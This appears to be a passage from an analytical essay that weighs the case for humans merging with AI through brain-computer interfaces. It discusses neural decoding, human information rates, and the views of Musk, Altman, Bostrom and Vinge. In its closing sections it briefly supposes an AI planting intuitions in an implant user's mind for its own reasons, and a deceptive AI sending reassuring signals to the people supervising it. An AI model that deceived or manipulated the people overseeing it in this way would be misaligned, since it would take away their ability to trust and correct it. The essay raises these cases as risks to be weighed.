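BrainGate supports the claim much better. Matthew Nagle in 2004 and Casey Harrell in 2023 both had Utah arrays, and Harrell had less than three times as many electrodes. By Hahn and colleagues' logarithmic rule, that difference accounts for little of the progress from an unsteady cursor to 56 words a minute. Neural networks and language models account for much more of it. Schwartz and colleagues thought in 2006 that a simple decoder might turn out to be as good as an elaborate one because users would learn to work with it, but they were wrong about speech.

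Theory played a larger part than this comparison suggests. In the 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues found that each neuron in a monkey's motor cortex fires most for movement in one preferred direction, and that the combined activity of many neurons predicts the direction in which the arm will move. Schwartz and colleagues write that nearly all the real-time decoders of 2006 relied on this finding. They contrast these decoders with classifiers, which look for consistent patterns and don't require an understanding of how neural activity relates to behaviour. Today's neural networks mostly belong to this second group.

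A classifier still needs electrodes in a useful place, and machine learning has been most successful where anatomists had already worked out what the neurons do. Of the 20 arrays that Hahn and colleagues studied, surgeons put 19 in the hand area of the motor cortex. Harrell's went in the area for speech. Neurologists had known roughly where both areas were for decades. The remaining array in the Hahn study went into a region further forward, and Hahn and colleagues left it out of their analysis of cursor control because its neurons responded too differently to compare.

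*NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes digital twins, neural networks that learn to predict how neurons respond to pictures. It extrapolates that three hours of recording from a monkey's first visual area would be enough to predict 80% of the explainable response to natural images, and that V4, a higher visual area, would need 26 hours. Predicting the first visual area this well would be impressive, because neuroscientists understand it poorly. Bruno Olshausen and David Field once estimated that they could not say what 85% of it was doing. Urai and colleagues report an experiment in which only about 18% of the neurons in that area of a mouse's brain responded to the striped patterns that researchers have long used to study it. The activity of others tracked the animal's fidgeting.

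A sufficiently accurate twin could help with writing as well as reading, since an engineer could search it for the stimulation that produces a desired response. Urai and colleagues think larger recordings also call for new theory. That view is compatible with using a twin, because a model can predict a response without anyone knowing what the response is for. Prediction may be enough for a visual implant, since the engineer knows which picture the user should see and can ask whether they saw it.

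Writing knowledge into the brain is harder because researchers can't train a system to do it without examples of stimulation that gave someone a fact, and they have none. Harrell's decoder learned from sentences he tried to say, so each recording was paired with the intended words. Researchers couldn't find a working pattern of stimulation by trial and error either. Even 100 electrodes that are either on or off allow 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 10³⁰, and a person who tried one every second for 80 years would get through only 2.5 billion. They first have to narrow the search, either with a theory of how the cortex stores knowledge or with a model trained on far richer recordings than anyone can now make in a human brain.

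## Merging with machines as a response to AI

Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have both argued that people may have to merge with AI to survive it, by joining their brains to computers so closely that they share in the abilities of advanced AI. Musk founded Neuralink in 2016, and Altman co-founded Merge Labs. Both companies aim to join brains to machines, although nobody knows how to put a fact into a healthy brain.

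### From Warwick's warnings to Merge Labs

In his 1997 book *March of the Machines*, Kevin Warwick argued that machines would become more intelligent than people and take control, perhaps by the middle of the 21st century. In September 1998, just after he first had a chip implanted in his arm, he told The Christian Science Monitor about "a school of thought" that people could keep up with machines by using silicon implants to help their intelligence. He called the idea "a bit science-fictiony" and admitted that his own chip did little, but he wanted to go part of the way. A later VICE profile quotes a starker warning, that people will one day switch on a machine and "won't be able to switch it off".

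Warwick saw implants as a defence against AI, while Kurzweil expects people and machines to grow together until the difference hardly matters. *We Are the Borg*, the science writer Sam Kean's American Scholar review of Kurzweil's 2024 book, quotes him predicting that by the late 2030s "our thinking itself will be largely nonbiological". The brain would then be the smaller part of the hybrid and might not control it.

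Musk made merging with AI the purpose of a company. *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026), an essay by a researcher who has joined a start-up in the field, quotes him saying in a 2017 interview that a tightly linked AI "wouldn't be 'other'". He said it would relate to a person's cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system, a set of older brain structures involved in emotion and drives. Zheng and Meister quote a technical reason he later gave for building the link, that "we have a bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow for communicating with computers.

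In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Altman argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will fight, and that merging is therefore probably the best outcome for humans. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, quotes the alternative Altman described, in which people serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and hands over control. Altman used "merge" loosely, for a process that could begin with close friendship with a chatbot and end with people uploading their brains to the cloud, which he told The New Yorker he would love.

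His recent statements are more modest. In 2025 he told journalists that he would like to think something and have ChatGPT respond, and that he might want a device that only reads. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people". Torres thinks he was trying to calm people worried about their jobs.

Merge Labs announced about $250 million in funding in January 2026, with OpenAI among the investors. It hopes to communicate with neurons using molecules and ultrasound, without putting electrodes into brain tissue. Constantin (2026), in *‘The pieces are finally in place’*, reports that another start-up, Bridge Neurotech, raised $13.5 million in October to read the brain with ultrasound, without surgery. Earlier attempts to avoid surgery give reason for caution. Facebook announced a plan in 2017 for fast typing directly from the brain but stopped work on the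 headset in 2021.

### The argument in four premises

The case for merging as a protection against AI depends on four claims:

1. AI will surpass people who rely on their own brains.
2. A fast link to AI would let people share its abilities.
3. The link can arrive in time.
4. Linked people would keep control of the AI, or at least a stake in what happens.

The argument holds only if all four steps are true. If each had a 70% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how an argument can be weak even if each step seems likely.

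Many critics of merging accept that AI will surpass people. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the symposium version of his essay, Vinge (1993) considered why it might not. Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued that computers cannot think as people do. Vinge also raised the possibility that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, which would have made the brain ten billion times as powerful as the computers of 1992.

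Such doubts have become harder to maintain. Kean recalls that in 2014 the cognitive scientist Tomaso Poggio thought computers were at least 20 years from interpreting images by themselves, but Google released a program that did so a month later. Zheng and Meister, who reject Musk's case for a brain link, expect machines to excel at every task people now perform.

A more capable AI threatens people only if it pursues aims they do not share or someone uses it against them. People who expect AI to remain a tool have less reason to merge with it.

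### Whether slow fingers are the bottleneck

Musk worries that people send information far more slowly than machines do, and the gap is real. Zimmer (2024), writing in the New York Times, puts the download rate of a typical American home at about 262 million bits per second, and an expert typist produces about 10 bits per second. Musk assumes that the brain has much more to send and that the fingers limit the rate.

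Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for the feeling that the mind contains many possible actions at once. The feeling arises because a person could do any one of about a thousand (2¹⁰) different things in the next second, but the mind handles them one at a time.

Their best evidence comes from tasks in which people take in information first and move afterward. In 2023 an American teenager, Tommy Cherry, studied a scrambled Rubik's Cube for about 5.5 seconds, put on a blindfold and solved it. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. Solving it took about 7.3 seconds. If his fingers had been a severe bottleneck, he should have needed far less time to study the cube than to turn it.

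Zheng and Meister collected similar figures for many activities:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's Cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Memorizing the order of a pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognizing objects | 30–50 |

The figure of 10 bits per second is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate, and some activities run several times faster. If a perfect link raised a person's output from the typist's 10 bits per second to 50, the highest rate in the table, the gain would be fivefold. It could happen only once, while the AI would continue to improve.

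Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and that he could just as well use a telephone. Neuralink's cursor record of 11.32 bits per second is consistent with this, but a pointing test could not reveal a faster stream of thought if one existed. All the figures in the table have a similar weakness, because they measure what people can show with their hands or voices. Jiang accepts the low rates for behaviour but leaves open whether plans or meanings flow faster inside the brain, though nobody has measured such a flow.

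### Replies to the 10-bit estimate

According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object in a reply to Zheng and Meister that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to movements that people control without thinking. In their view, controlling these movements occupies most of the neurons in the brain and spinal cord and accounts for most of the information a person processes.

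Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, makes a similar point with a calculation. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, considers 14 groups of joints, gives each ten possible positions and updates them ten times a second:

14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second

This is too high, because it treats every joint and every tenth of a second as independent. When people walk, their joints move together, and each position largely follows from the last. Moravec made the same mistake when he multiplied by the number of fibres in the corpus callosum. Still, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski are probably right that the body does much more than the conscious mind decides.

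Their objection does little to support Musk's argument, though. People would want to send an AI their questions, plans and ideas, which are products of deliberate thought. A link to the brain's unconscious control of movement might let someone move a robot body gracefully without helping them understand what a more intelligent machine was doing.

Angle, whose company promotes high data rates, concedes that even an interface to the whole brain could send everything a person wants to do over a 1959 telephone modem, at 100 bits per second. He thinks this estimate undermines the hope that people will transcend their limits once they no longer depend on slow hands and mouths, because engineers would have to replace thinking itself.

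He defends fast interfaces because of what they would let patients experience. He imagines a fairground game in which a player throws a ball into the left basket on seeing a cat and the right basket on seeing a dog. Each picture requires only a one-bit decision, so a blind and paralyzed player could take part by hearing "cat" and answering "left", but would miss the fun of seeing, aiming and throwing. This is a good reason to build better implants for patients, but it is irrelevant to whether people can keep up with AI.

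The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit on conscious thought. He added that nobody really knows why the limit exists, so his pessimism about engineering is an informed guess.

Jiang suggests a possible reason. Mammals' brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand, yet their electrical rhythms have similar frequencies. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has proposed that muscles help set these frequencies. Muscle proteins are much the same in all mammals, so the brain has to deliver its commands within similar intervals whatever its size. If he is right, the brain's timing has adapted to the speed of the body, and intentions thousands of times faster would need a different kind of timing. A person could still have many slow thoughts at once under this account, but people seem unable to do that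 either.

The need to decide what one means is a further limit. Several candidate words may be active in the brain at once, and people prepare actions that they then cancel. Jiang argues that the more of this activity a decoder detects, the more the user has to check before any of it counts as something they wanted to say.

### Telepathy at 96 words a minute

Naomi Bashkansky hopes to make much of that checking unnecessary. She left OpenAI in July 2026 for Conduit, a start-up that trains AI models to turn brain activity, recorded without surgery, into text. She predicts that within a couple of years people will mostly talk to AI with their thoughts, and that the AI will feel like an extension of themselves instead of a brilliant colleague they struggle to keep up with.

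She illustrates this with a morning in 2027. Wearing a headband, she looks over an AI agent's work and feels confused by a graph, annoyed by a paragraph and curious about some equations. Every ten seconds, the headband's software turns these vague reactions into an instruction and sends it. The three instructions total 48 words in 30 seconds, or 96 words a minute, which is about 8 bits per second at one bit per character. Someone speaking at an ordinary pace could dictate them faster.

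A user would save effort because she would not have to put her wishes into words or even form them fully. That could make AI much more pleasant to use. But the software would choose most of the words, and a user who felt only vague annoyance could not easily say whether the resulting instruction was what she had wanted.

As evidence of progress, Bashkansky reports how closely the model's output matches the meaning of what people wrote. The match improves by the same amount each time the hours of data double, so each gain takes twice as much new data as the last. She gives no score that would show how far the model is from producing usable sentences. Commercial headbands have been slow. The one Pino and colleagues tested reached 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second, about a tenth of what the same people managed with a mouse, and it relied largely on muscle signals.

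### Bostrom's case for keeping the machine outside

Bashkansky's headband is mainly a better way to get information out of the brain. To share an AI's abilities, people would also have to take in its knowledge. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that healthy people can already get most of the benefits of a brain link through screens and ordinary senses, without the risks of surgery.

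He pointed out that the eye sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second and that the visual cortex is very good at finding meaning in them. A screen can already fill that channel. Understanding what the screen shows is the slow part, and another cable into the brain would not speed that up. Adults read non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*. At that rate, an AI's report of 100,000 words would take seven hours to read, however quickly it reached the screen.

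Bostrom also answered those who hoped the brain would learn to use an implant, as infants learn to use their eyes. If the brain can learn to find patterns in a new stream of signals, he asked, why not present the same patterns as images or sounds? Some blind people have learned to see through a camera when a device pressed its image onto the skin of their backs, which supports his argument.

He argued that sending thoughts directly would not solve the problem, because each brain stores ideas in its own way. The two sides would need a shared code, and language already is one. People's concepts also differ more than they realize. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites research that found 5 to 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, each of whom assumed the others shared their own.

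Kean adds that an AI may think too differently from people for a direct connection to make sense. His example is Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Asked to name an elected body with 736 members, it correctly chose the European Parliament, but its third guess was "universal suffrage". Watson predates today's language models, which learned from human writing and are also the best available models of how the brain's language areas respond. Translation between brains and AI therefore looks more feasible than Kean suggests, at least for ideas people can express in words.

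Bostrom's argument is weaker for signals leaving the brain. People cannot show a mental image directly, and describing one takes a long time. Bashkansky expects that by 2030 AI companies will train models to accept encoded brain activity directly, so that users can send pictures they could not easily describe. If this works, users will gain a new ability, not just a faster way to type. They could tell the AI more about what they wanted, but they would still have to read, watch or listen to find out what it had done.

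### The race between implants and AI

Implants have improved much more slowly than AI. The number of channels in human implants has doubled about every six years since 2004, and patients' top rate of producing text has doubled about every four years since 1999. In March 2025 the research group METR estimated that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model could handle tasks of about one hour early that year and nearly five hours by November, and later models have gone further.

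The number of implant channels doubles in six years. Over the same period, the length of tasks AI can complete would double about ten times at METR's rate, a thousandfold increase. The comparison is rough because neither measure tracks intelligence, but the rates would have to be badly wrong for implants to be catching up.

The enthusiasts' own dates also suggest that merging would come too late. In October 2025 Altman gave OpenAI the goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Bashkansky expects work on writing to the brain to be at an early stage in 2030 and to give her a sixth sense by 2035. Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 and largely nonbiological thinking about a decade later. On any of these schedules, AI would surpass unaided people years before they had a link to it, and they would most need protection during those years.

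One reply is that AI will speed up neuroscience. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman suggested that a breakthrough in materials one year might lead to fast brain-computer interfaces the next. Machine learning has already transformed speech decoders, so some acceleration is likely. But parts of the work cannot go much faster. Researchers must wait a decade to see how an electrode behaves in a brain over that time, and they need volunteers for every trial. Kean makes the same objection, that "there's no Moore's Law for tomatoes," to Kurzweil's hopes for medicine and farming.

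Rapid help from AI would also complicate the argument. An AI that could solve the remaining problems in a year would already be far better at science than people are, so they would have to trust its designs for a device in their own heads. They should accept the operation only if the AI deserved that trust, in which case they would have less need of the device as protection. Leitl made a related point in 2001, arguing that anyone able to build advanced links could already build enormously powerful computers.

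The other reply is that people might slow AI down. Bashkansky allows that society may choose to "pace ourselves", and a delay of a few decades would make the timing much more plausible. Vinge doubted that any agreement to slow down would last. He thought every advance in automation brought such large economic and military advantages that banning it would only ensure that someone else got it first.

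### What the human part would contribute

Even if the link arrived in time and worked, the human would be the slower and less capable part of the combination. Anyone proposing such a merger would have to explain why the human would make the decisions.

Musk has compared a person's role in a merger with AI to that of the limbic system, which supplies fear, hunger and attachment while the cortex works out what to do about them. A person could likewise supply the wants and an AI the means. The comparison's weakness is that the cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body and die with it, whereas companies train an AI separately, and it would keep running if its user disconnected or died. The cortex also regularly satisfies the older drives in ways that defeat their purpose, as when people use contraception, and an AI could do the same with its user's wishes.

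Chess provides some evidence of how much a human partner can contribute. In 2005 two amateurs using three computers won an online tournament of the kind Vinge had proposed, against teams that included grandmasters. Their win suggested that a skilled user could add a great deal to a machine. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing. A faster link between player and program would not have prevented this, because the player had no useful corrections left to make.

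Unlike chess, life has no fixed goal, so someone has to choose the goals. Defenders of merging can argue that humans would choose them, and that this needs very little bandwidth. A captain steers a ship with a few orders, and a single bit is enough to stop an engine. Zheng and Meister imagine roads redesigned for machines that think at thousands of bits per second. A person who supplied 10 bits per second alongside a machine working at 1,000 would make only 1% of the choices, but those could be the ones that matter.

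This is the most convincing account of how a person could stay in charge, but it also removes much of the reason for an implant. A keyboard can carry 10 bits per second, and a button can send a command to stop. Whether the machine obeys depends on alignment, the work of making an AI pursue the aims that people intend. People can direct a well-aligned machine from outside, and faster input would not help them control a badly aligned one.

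A link that stimulates the brain could even shift control towards the machine. In Bashkansky's scenario for 2035, the AI gives her flashes of intuition that feel like her own thinking. She would struggle to tell a sound intuition from one the AI had planted for its own reasons. Moravec's monkey, which suddenly wanted to reach for a chess piece, was in a similar position. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* warns that attackers could hijack implants that stimulate the brain, and that users may come to trust an algorithm's output more than their own judgement. The essay is about medical devices, which have limited effects. An AI smarter than its user and able to influence their moods and memories would be much more dangerous than a hacker with access to a tremor implant.

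Altman's argument about two species does not address the possibility that people could merge with some AIs and still build others that had no human part. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous versions. A human partner who had to understand and approve each step would be a similar handicap. Companies and armies would be tempted to leave the person out, unless laws or customers required one.

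### Vinge's doubts about safety

Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would prove clearly safer than building AI. By the end of his essay, he was sure only that people should consider it, because it might give them more options.

One of Vinge's reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge agreed that this was a danger and traced it to evolution, which has taught people to treat competition as deadly. He thought a mind built from scratch might be much kinder than "one with a kernel based on fang and talon". Merging might keep human motives in charge, and those include ambition and cruelty as well as compassion. Vinge did not claim to know whether a mind built from scratch would have better motives or worse ones.

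Torres takes up the worry about an elite, asking who would own the computers and who would get to merge, and is certain that the billionaires who control the technology would never share it. That is too strong, since the same industry has sold smartphones to billions of people. Unequal access is still a serious concern, because implants require surgeons and have spread slowly even when they work well, as cochlear implants did. If AI improved quickly, a few people with a lead of a few years might gain power that nobody could later take from them, leaving most of humanity without a stake in the future.

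Success might also change the people who achieved it. Vinge imagined a mind that kept growing and then looked back at its beginnings. He asked, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?" Torres argues that uploaded minds, which could share memories and would have no bodies, would belong to a new species. This argument applies to Kurzweil's largely nonbiological thinkers but not to someone wearing a headband, who remains human. The best outcome Vinge could hope for was that humans would become their own successors and treat those who stayed behind kindly.

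### What a partial merge could still offer

A brain-computer link could be worth having even if it did not keep everyone level with superintelligent machines and raised a healthy person's output only a few times over. Jiang doubts that much larger gains are possible but expects early improvements to be substantial, because interfaces can bypass damaged nerves, correct errors and reduce the effort of giving commands. A few researchers who worked better with AI might also help make it safe, a version of Yudkowsky's thought that "sometimes one mind is enough".

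Funding for this research is easier to defend than the philosophical case for merging with machines, because a company that tries and fails to build a fast link between brain and computer may still produce a device that lets a paralyzed person speak. Someone who thought the full argument had only a few per cent chance of being right could therefore support the research, provided they did not treat it as a substitute for work on alignment.

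Bashkansky gives another reason for sending signals into the brain. In her scenario for 2030, she controls her laptop by thought through a headband, but she compares this to moving arms that have lost all feeling, and she wants to feel what her AI agent feels. Such feedback might help people supervise many agents at once, since nobody can read everything they write. It would help only if the signal reflected what the agents were doing, and a deceptive AI could send a reassuring signal as easily as it could write a reassuring sentence.

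Recordings from the brain might also help with alignment directly. The 2024 review *NeuroAI for AI Safety* discusses using them to train AI systems to process information more as people do, in the hope that such systems would be easier to predict and would share more human judgements. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites some evidence that brain scans can make a language model better at reasoning. But a model that reasons better may not have better motives, and Vinge's remark about fang and talon is a reminder that a very human mind can still be dangerous. This research could go ahead without anyone merging with an AI, because laboratory volunteers could supply the recordings.
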